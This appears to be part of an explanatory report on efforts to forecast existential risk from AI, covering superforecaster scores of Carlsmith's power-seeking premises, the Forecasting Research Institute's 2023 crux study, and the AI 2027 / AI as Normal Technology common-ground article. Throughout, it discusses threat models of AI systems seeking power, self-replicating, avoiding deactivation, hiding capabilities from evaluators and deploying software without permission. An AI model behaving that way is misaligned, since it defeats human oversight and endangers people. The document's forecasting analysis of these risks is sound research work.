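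The reviewers may also have been scoring different claims. Open Philanthropy told them in its review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that the claims were imprecise, and asked only for a loose sense of how likely they were. Soares said he was substituting his own, broader idea of which AI systems to worry about. Some of the gap between reviewers' scores on any premise may therefore come from differing definitions.

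### The superforecasters' scores

Open Philanthropy later gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters score the same premises. Twenty-one superforecasters, including ten classed as AI experts, scored them individually in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, joined by other superforecasters, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023.

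In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared superforecasters' estimates of the premises with his own. Their final medians were higher than his for timelines (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but much lower for high-impact failures (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%). The group's overall estimate was 1%.

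The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build AI systems with dangerous tendencies, but far less likely that those systems would permanently take over. Their scores for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their scores for the other three premises multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The largest difference was over disempowerment, and a general belief that societies recover from shocks would also affect that premise most. That fits Karger's suggestion about the tournament that forecasters differ over how fragile the world is.

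The low score for catastrophe is different because it depends on what people value and how they interpret the word. Six of the ten AI experts gave this premise 20% or less, while seven of the other eleven superforecasters gave it 95% or more. Carlsmith considered it mostly a philosophical question and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

Carlsmith changed his overall view only slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Scoring the premises had located the disagreement but did little to reduce it. He suspected that much of it came from how much weight people gave to considerations they all knew about, which is harder to argue over than whether a consideration applies.

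### Does splitting an argument lower the total?

Soares thought that Carlsmith's format was biased towards low numbers. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50%, so an argument with n steps gets a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy. Soares noticed the effect in his own quick scores, which gave 77% when he used three steps and 69% when he used six.

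Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. But when people estimate these probabilities, they may not fully imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that civilization is competent or incompetent at handling new dangers. If it is incompetent, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is competent, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. But the probability that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, which is about 27%. Someone who scored each step assuming the earlier ones had happened would give 50% to the first, 82% to the second and 89% to the third, because each step that happens is further evidence that civilization is incompetent.

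The belief about competence accounts for most of the disagreement in this example, yet it isn't one of the six steps. Carlsmith's premises could likewise leave out a worldview assumption that raises or lowers several scores together. A reader who goes through the scores one at a time would then see several moderate disagreements and might miss the large one causing them.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix he merged the six premises into three, scored them at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since he already had the 5% in mind and was trying to be consistent. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but Soares replied that this changes nothing. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if any of the six premises fails, so someone who puts each at 50% will still conclude that survival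 is almost certain.

Soares's alternative was to list what survival requires. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These numbers were illustrative and not Soares's own, but a cautious person can arrive at a 1.6% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether they list the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. The two camps in 2023 had a similar disagreement about which claim was the extraordinary one.

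Carlsmith answered that some claims do require many things to go a certain way, and that merging the steps can hide this. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He also doubted that survival requires everything on Soares's list, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Effective Altruism Forum commenter violet hour similarly argued that it takes many assumptions to claim that any single failure would be fatal.

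Carlsmith's list leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and Soares's leaves out survival without one of the requirements. Scoring both lists and explaining why the results differ is probably the best check, though it takes more work than most reviewers did. Carlsmith also proposed making a separate premise of any factor that links the steps, and named general civilizational incompetence and a very fast jump in AI capabilities as candidates.

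The superforecasters' scores offer some evidence about the bias, because their survey compared multiplying with estimating the total directly. Their final medians multiply to 0.2%, while their direct estimate was 1%. That gap is in the direction Soares would expect, but it could arise without the bias, because the product of several medians can differ from the median total for mathematical reasons. In the September 2022 scores, the medians multiply to 0.9%, which is higher than the median total of 0.3%.

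Most of the 21 forecasters gave a total close to the product of their own premise scores. Most of the others gave a higher total, and two gave a much higher one. One of these two gave a total of 15%, though their scores multiply to 0.4%, and the other gave 5%, though theirs multiply to 0.007%. They may have misread a question. If they didn't, their premise scores can't explain their totals.

### Maps that readers fill in themselves

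Argument maps let anyone try this kind of scoring. One type, the Bayesian network, can handle linked premises. Each claim is a node, and arrows connect it to the claims whose probability depends on it, so one node for civilizational competence could influence several others. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on such networks, describes one from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project that included Carlsmith's argument as a component.

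*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, May 2026) presents a simpler map, a tree of possible worlds. It came from "Assumptions of the Doom Debate", a project at AI Safety Camp, where participants work on research in teams. The tree first separates worlds where AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether the danger comes mainly from one system or from several. It divides the single-system worlds further by whether the system understands what a catastrophe is and whether it expects to cause one.

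Users enter the probability of each branch and the probability of catastrophe within it. If E is a catastrophe and A is the claim that AI makes one more likely, the total is

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A).

If a user gives A a 50% chance of being true, and puts the risk at 20% if A is true and 1% if A is false, the total risk is 10.5%.

The tree adds up branches instead of multiplying along one path, so extra branches don't automatically push the total down. This removes one bias, but the tree still isn't neutral, because a user who enters 50% everywhere, which is also the map's reset setting, gets a 50% chance of catastrophe however many branches there are. Entering 50% for each of Carlsmith's six premises gives 1.6%.

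The map has two tools for finding where a disagreement lies. One calculates how much a small change in each answer would change the total. The other compares two people and shows what would happen if one adopted the other's answer to a single question. Herrington and colleagues point out that agreement on one question can widen the overall gap. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, the product of Kokotajlo's answers was 44% and the product of Wallace's was 2%, but Wallace gave high-impact failures a higher probability, 95% against Kokotajlo's 90%. If Kokotajlo had adopted Wallace's number, his product would have risen to 46%, further from Wallace's.

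While building the tree, its makers also realized they had been assuming that dangerous AI would want to cause harm. They had hardly considered a powerful, well-meaning system that makes a mistake. After thinking about it, they judged such a mistake significantly more likely than before.

Herrington and colleagues wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, so they built it from mathematical statements. The equation above holds for everyone if the branches don't overlap and together cover every case, a condition stated in a second post on the map. But no equation determines which questions belong in the tree. Readers complained that the tree left out how fast AI would advance, whether current alignment techniques would keep working and how governments would respond. Some saw no use in asking whether the AI understands what a catastrophe is. Herrington's team conceded that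 some people will find parts of any shared structure meaningless even though others consider them essential.

The choice of questions also varied within the project. A participant recalls in *Are we locked into p(doom)?* that several members made their own trees. A shared version had about a dozen nodes on what AI systems could do and only two on the world around them, one for human policy and one for whether development could continue. The superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him mostly about whether society would contain the damage, and that tree had almost no nodes where they could have recorded this disagreement.

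Carlsmith's argument has the same problem, because other people divide it differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. Carlsmith's premise on alignment difficulty combines the two. Someone who expects AI systems to have good goals would give it a low score, and so would someone who expects misaligned goals but doubts that they lead to power-seeking.

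The AI Safety Camp map also includes worldview profiles for prominent people, which an AI model estimated from their public statements. These people have not endorsed the profiles, so it is unclear whether they would recognize their own views in them. Comparing two profiles shows the model's estimate of where two people disagree, which may differ from their own account.

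## Eight weeks of argument between skeptical and concerned forecasters, 2023

The term "adversarial collaboration" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In science, it usually involves running an experiment. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes (2025) reports on one such project, which tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence. The project ran two studies with 6,181 people, following plans registered in advance.

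No experiment can test whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked skeptical and concerned forecasters to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. A question about an event is a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of that risk.

The project followed up on the 2022 tournament, which critics said had given people too little time and too weak a version of the case for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, or they might expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or hold different worldviews. The project explored the worldview explanation only through participants' remarks.

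### Who took part and what they did

The eleven skeptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons for it. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The Institute looked for eleven concerned participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. It expected all of their forecasts to be above 10%, but their first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%.

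The Institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the skeptics had extra preparation. They read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that argues for taking advanced AI seriously, and most of them attended three question sessions with risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no equivalent preparation in the skeptics' arguments, so the project was a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds than of whether concerned people would.

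Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that an event would happen and their estimate of existential risk if it did. The Institute used these two numbers and the participant's current estimate of existential risk to calculate what the estimate would be if the event did not happen.

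### Why some forecasts moved

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and no one in that group raised theirs. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged, and the last corrected a typing error.

Judging by the individual forecasts, argument seems to have had little to do with the fall in the concerned median. The median of eleven forecasts is the sixth-highest, and the same participant held that position at the beginning and at the end, so the fall from 25% to 20% reflects only that person's change in forecast. This participant said that reactions to AI in the preceding months had been more serious than they expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. Two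 others gave similar reasons for lowering their forecasts. One went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public awareness and a statement signed by leading figures in AI, and the other went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation.

Discussion or new evidence seems to have moved two of the remaining three. One went from 65% to 55% because forum discussions and the crux questions had made it seem more likely that AI would take over without quickly killing everyone, though this person still expected humans to lose control. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% because they found that the record of modern humans driving other human species extinct was less bleak than they had thought. The third gave no reason.

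The skeptics' reasons were more varied. One raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1% because they worried about a dangerous period in which AI systems have growing control over humans but are not yet clearly superior. Another had assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and found that their product was about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had given directly. They halved their estimate to 0.1%, saying they had been "hedging up".

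One skeptic, who started at 0.000001%, told someone on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic then realized that this made no sense, because someone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it now. They raised their forecast tenfold, and later tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

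### How well the camps understood each other

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants afterwards for the best arguments on each side, the two camps gave mostly the same answers. Both said the best arguments for skepticism were the difficulty of killing everyone, the many steps extinction would require, and the lack of real-world evidence. They said the best arguments for concern were rapid AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies' incentives to be careless.

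A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics did include an argument for preparing for very dangerous possibilities even if they are unlikely, which the concerned participants had stressed much less. Someone who hears only a case for precaution when the other side means that disaster is the default outcome has missed something important, even if they get the other five arguments right.

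Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with their opponents in the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement, but in their conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because deeper understanding may take longer than two months to develop.

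### Measuring how much a crux matters

The second explanation was that the camps expect different things by 2030. To test it, the Institute needed a way to measure how much each question mattered. It used two measures, both based on a forecaster's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the right probability is p and someone says q, the expected loss in log score is

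D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart.

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much one person expects to learn about existential risk from its answer. Suppose someone's estimate of the risk is r, they give the event a probability c, and their estimate will become r₁ if it happens and r₀ if it doesn't. Then

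VOI = c × D(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀, r).

A question therefore has a high VOI only if it could change someone's estimate a lot and is reasonably likely to do so. For example, suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will show certain dangerous behavior by 2030 at 35%. If seeing that behavior would raise their estimate to 28%, not seeing it would lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the question's VOI is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum. The concerned group's best questions had about the same VOI.

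By contrast, a question has no VOI for someone whose estimate would stay the same either way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic at 3% (all the names are aliases). Eve saw a 15% chance that AI would drive major cyberattacks by 2030, but would have stayed at 3% if it did.

Several popular indicators were worthless by this measure for the median person in both camps. They included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year, whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would write review articles and hit apps by itself. Some participants pointed out that 4% growth was not unusual in the late 1990s.

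Wording may explain why other questions scored zero. Both camps thought instrumental convergence was important, yet the median person in each saw no value in a question that asked for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another complained that everything depended on who was judging.

The camps also wanted answers to different questions. Apart from questions about whether their own peers would change their minds, the concerned group's best cruxes included a war between major powers, which would have raised the median estimate to 40%. The skeptics' next-best crux was whether top superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of killing everyone by 2100. Looking into either question would have been of little use to the other side.

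### Blake, Yael and the evaluation crux

While VOI concerns one person, the second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's estimates. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. It is positive if the answer should bring them closer and negative if it should push them apart.

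Calculating an expected disagreement requires a single probability for the event, but the two people usually have different ones. The Institute converts both to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability.

With eleven people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs of opponents. The best crux for 49 of them, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions, was a question about METR, then called ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Participants forecast whether by the end of 2030 METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs.

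Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, who were the median pair on this question:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

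Blake's probability of 15% equals odds of 0.176, and Yael's 31.5% equals odds of 0.460. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is 22.2% of 30.3 plus 77.8% of 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1.0 point lower than before.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly different expected gap of 21.48 points, a fall of 1.2, because they mix two scales. On the logarithmic measure, the pair's disagreement falls from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, which is the 5.35% reduction they report, allowing for rounding. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives their 21.48. But a 5.35% fall in the logarithmic measure doesn't mean the gap in points falls by 5.35%, and the correct expected gap is 21.7 points. With either figure, the best crux from 250 ideas would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

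### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Part of the reason is that Yael can't expect the evaluation to raise or lower their estimate on average. Yael's two possible future estimates are 30.5% and 19.4%, and their average, weighted by the probability Yael gives each, is 22.9%, which is Yael's current estimate. The same is true of any consistent forecaster.

The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses a 22.2% chance of the alarming result, while Yael puts that chance at 31.5%. Multiplying this difference of 9.3 percentage points by the 11.1 points between Yael's two future estimates gives the whole fall of 1.0 point. Blake contributes almost nothing because Blake's estimate would hardly change whatever the result.

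A crux is good when two people disagree strongly about what will happen and at least one of them would change their estimate a lot on learning the answer. Ideally they also agree about what the answer would mean. In an invented example from the study, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't, but both would put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it came. Learning the answer would remove about 40% of their disagreement in expectation.

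The camps found no question like that. They disagreed about whether evaluators would find the dangerous capabilities, with a median forecast of 25% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. They also disagreed about what such a finding would mean. It would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. Most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing by 2030 and the concerned participants lower their estimates slightly.

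Some individuals would have changed their forecasts more sharply. Kim, a skeptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that could copy itself and hide from its makers would be "an incredibly scary thing". Ume, in the concerned camp, would have gone from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to pass such a test would also be clever enough not to reveal itself, so a system that showed these abilities openly would probably be on our side.

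Other participants suspected that a positive finding might not mean much. Blake distinguished a model that does these things unprompted in the real world from one that evaluators pressure into doing them in a test. Eve thought safety organizations had an incentive to conclude that the criteria had technically been met. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, one reader found some of the definitions confusing and thought one requirement was far harder than the others for models that need specialized hardware. If a "yes" could mean anything from a result produced under pressure in a test to an escaped AI, two people can give different estimates because they are imagining different events.

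The skeptics' low starting estimates also limit how likely they can think it is that any question will raise those estimates greatly. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, because even if their estimate fell to zero in the other 90% of cases, the average would be 0.1%, their current estimate. This limit doesn't imply that skeptics are closed-minded, because anyone's current estimate should already reflect how they expect it to change.

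For some pairs, the same crux is expected to narrow the disagreement by much more than the 5% for the median pair. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave a 55% chance to the evaluation finding, while Flint, a skeptic who put the risk at 1.1%, gave it 1%. Riley's estimate would fall to about 24% if evaluators found nothing, so the expected gap between them narrows from 28.9 to 23.9 points, a 23% reduction on the logarithmic measure.

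The study also asked participants about each crux separately, never in combination. A single event might leave a skeptic's forecast at 0.2%, but three or four surprises together might have a much larger effect. Even so, 70 years of the forecast period would remain after 2030, and much of what the camps disagree about may happen in that time.

### How a crux can widen a gap

Some questions had negative VOD, meaning that learning the answer was expected to move the two groups further apart. One example is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which participants called transformative growth. The median probability was 43% among concerned forecasters and 2% among skeptics, and the lowest concerned forecast, 15%, was above the highest skeptical one, 11.2%.

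This question had a higher VOI for the concerned group than any question resolving by 2030, but it seems less than ideal as a crux because participants disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five in favor of growth being a good sign.

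Vincent and Stella, both concerned forecasters, would have moved their risk estimates in opposite directions if AI transformed the economy. Vincent thought that AI able to do this would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world, so Vincent's estimate would be 60% with transformative growth and 13.9% without it. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Transformative growth would therefore mean that people had built extremely powerful AI and kept it under control, so Stella's estimate would fall to 1% with such growth and rise to 19.8% without it.

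Stella and Vincent are now each paired with a skeptic who gives transformative growth a 2% chance and whose risk estimate would stay at 0.1% whatever happened. Stella gives growth a 52% chance, and Stella's current risk estimate works out at about 10%. Combining 52% with the skeptic's 2% gives a 13% chance of growth. At that probability, Stella's expected future estimate is about 17%, so the gap with the skeptic widens from 10 points to 17. Vincent gives growth a 35% chance, and the same calculation lowers Vincent's risk estimate from 30% to about 18%, narrowing the gap by nearly 12 points.

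Stella, who would be most relieved by growth, becomes more worried if the skeptics are right that it won't come, because she loses her main reason for hope. Across all 121 pairs, the median effect was a 5% increase in disagreement, about as large as the decrease from the evaluation crux.

This result also complicates the evidence from the tournament, where experts were more worried than superforecasters and the two groups disagreed sharply about economic growth. At least six of the eleven concerned participants in 2023 thought growth would make catastrophe less likely, so expecting faster growth can't be why they were more worried.

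### Where four of the cruxes stand in December 2026

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but the wording of four of them already allows a comparison with events:

| Event, by 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | Met |
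| AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | 65% | 70% | Unsettled |
| AI writes software that is better at writing AI software, unasked, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | No known case |
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can plan replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | No known finding |

AI met the mathematics condition in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the skeptics had given it a higher probability than the concerned group. This counts against the view that skeptics are unworried because they underestimate AI's abilities.

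It was also a poor crux, because in 2023 the median skeptic said that such a result would leave their estimate at about 0.12%, and the median concerned participant said it would leave theirs at 20%. If those answers were accurate, the achievement should have barely changed the gap between the two groups.

The coding question is harder to judge because it requires AI to write bug-free code reliably. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that code doesn't have to be bug-free. Even a clear "yes" would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

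AI also does a growing share of AI research, including work on its own successors, but it does so because companies ask it to. The third question is about an AI that improves and releases AI software "without being asked." The participants agreed almost unanimously that this would be a bad sign, mostly because nobody would have asked the AI to do it.

The question behind the evaluation crux stays open for another four years. In October 2026, METR reviewed the AI company Anthropic's assessment of its own models and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR is unlikely to have written that if it had already concluded that leading models could replicate, gather resources and escape deactivation in the wild.

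Only new risk estimates from the same 22 people would show whether the camps have converged. The Institute's later panel found experts and superforecasters moving closer together on AI's overall impact by 2026, but it surveyed different people about a different question. Asking the 2023 participants again would be an easy and useful test, because they have already said how much the mathematics result should change their estimates.

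Their answers may not hold up. In 2023 concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but during the same two months three of them lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously.

### Disagreement about when, and about what kind of disaster

The third explanation was that the camps have different long-run expectations, and here the study found much more. At a participant's suggestion, the Institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale in the median country, which had recently scored about 5.7. The median chances of at least one of them were:

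| Period | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The gap between the two groups, more than a hundredfold on existential catastrophe by 2100, narrows to 40% versus 30%. On this evidence, the skeptics also think AI is dangerous, but they see the danger as more spread out over time and less likely to end in extinction.

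The agreement is probably less exact than it looks. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but the gap shows how imprecise these numbers are. A forecast for the year 3023 may also reflect little more than a sense that a thousand years is a long time. The question combines extinction with misery that humanity could recover from, so two people could both answer 30% while fearing very different outcomes.

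The two camps disagreed about the timing of what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a median probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. But when the Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

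The Institute held follow-up calls with three skeptics to find out what they expected to happen in those centuries. Some of their answers concerned AI's limits. The last few percent of tasks might take much longer than the rest, as with self-driving cars, and physical skills might be harder for machines than reasoning. Two of the skeptics doubted how far AI could get by learning from text, and said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory data the way humans do.

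The groups also disagreed about whether society would adopt powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop it by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. The superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him on a similar point.

In the survey, the camps' disagreement varied by kind of disaster. The concerned group's median probability that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was about 0.02%. Their medians for humans using AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a future in which people use AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state.

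The skeptics weren't more optimistic about good outcomes either. The concerned group's median probability for a future with powerful AI and very high well-being was 38%, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics. For a middling future with well-being much like today's, the medians were 10% for the concerned group and 25.5% for the skeptics. The concerned participants expected AI to make the future either wonderful or disastrous, while the skeptics expected something more ordinary. This makes it hard to explain their disagreement by saying that one group is more pessimistic than the other.

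### What 22 people can show

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. The subtitle of the 2024 report referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's subtitle mentions only its limits. Peer review adds some assurance about the analysis, but it can't fix problems with the sample.

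The Institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians is partly a product of the recruitment and doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The recruitment also left out people between the two extremes, who might have been the most likely to change their minds. Choosing good advocates may have made the group even less likely to change its views, since people who can present a position clearly have often held it for a long time.

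Open Philanthropy's role is another limitation. It paid for the project, its staff helped choose the concerned participants, and a panel of its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose all of this, and there is no sign that it biased the forecasts. But a funder with different contacts might have found concerned people with other worries, and so different cruxes.

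Participants' views on AI risk also correlated with their backgrounds. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters, and none of the concerned participants were recruited as such, although several had strong forecasting records. When the camps wanted different evidence, the reason could have been their views on AI or one group's years of forecasting elections and wars. Including more superforecasters who were concerned and more AI researchers who were skeptical would have helped to separate these explanations.

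The rankings of cruxes are also uncertain. The Institute redrew its sample at random many times to see which results depended on the particular eleven people in each camp. The concerned group's top few cruxes stayed near the top, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise.

Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. One question was about existential risk after two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% when they spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate without any disasters. One of them said 90% and another 6%.

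The study had no comparison group, so even the small convergence is hard to interpret. Eleven similar people who followed the news for those two months without talking to a skeptic might have lowered their estimates just as much.

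## The joint article by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, 2025

In November 2025, two teams with opposite expectations about AI published a list of things they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. Three of its six authors belong to the team behind a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, and two expect AI's effects to take decades. The sixth, the researcher Nicholas Carlini, brought them together. Unlike the forecasters in the 2023 project, the six followed no fixed procedure and gave no probabilities of catastrophe. The two teams disagree about how fast and how far AI will change the world, a question that also divided the 2023 project's two camps once they looked beyond 2030.

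### The two works of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI system to help build the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Kokotajlo had put the risk at 65%. The scenario uses a "progress multiplier", where 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. By December, AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. One of the systems develops goals its makers didn't intend and starts working against them. The story has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and humans stay in control in the slowdown. The team recommends neither ending and describes its aim as predictive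 accuracy. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though its median dates were later.

Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but over decades. New methods have to become products, people have to start using those products, and organizations have to change to benefit from them. Each of these stages can only happen so fast. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have time to respond to AI because its benefits and harms come mostly from using it rather than inventing it. They recommend resilience,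 meaning preparations that limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. They oppose nonproliferation, or restricting powerful AI to a few actors, because they think it would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

### Eleven shared claims

The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini went there to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised not to find any. Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations at the workshop and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until they thought it represented their views.

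Several of the claims refer to "strong AGI", which the article defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

| What both teams accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology, and people whose tasks it takes over can probably switch to others | The AI 2027 team thinks this may stop being true somewhat before strong AGI |
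| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether a company could build it in the lab, without slow feedback from real-world use |
| 3. AI may outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | How much benchmark scores reveal about useful work |
| 4. At the end of 2029 AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether such failures will probably end within ten years or last much longer |
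| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other ways of controlling AI would still work on strong AGI |
| 7. Current AI should not control critical systems | The AI 2027 team might accept this later, for systems rigorously shown to be safe |
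| 8. Developers should disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | None stated |
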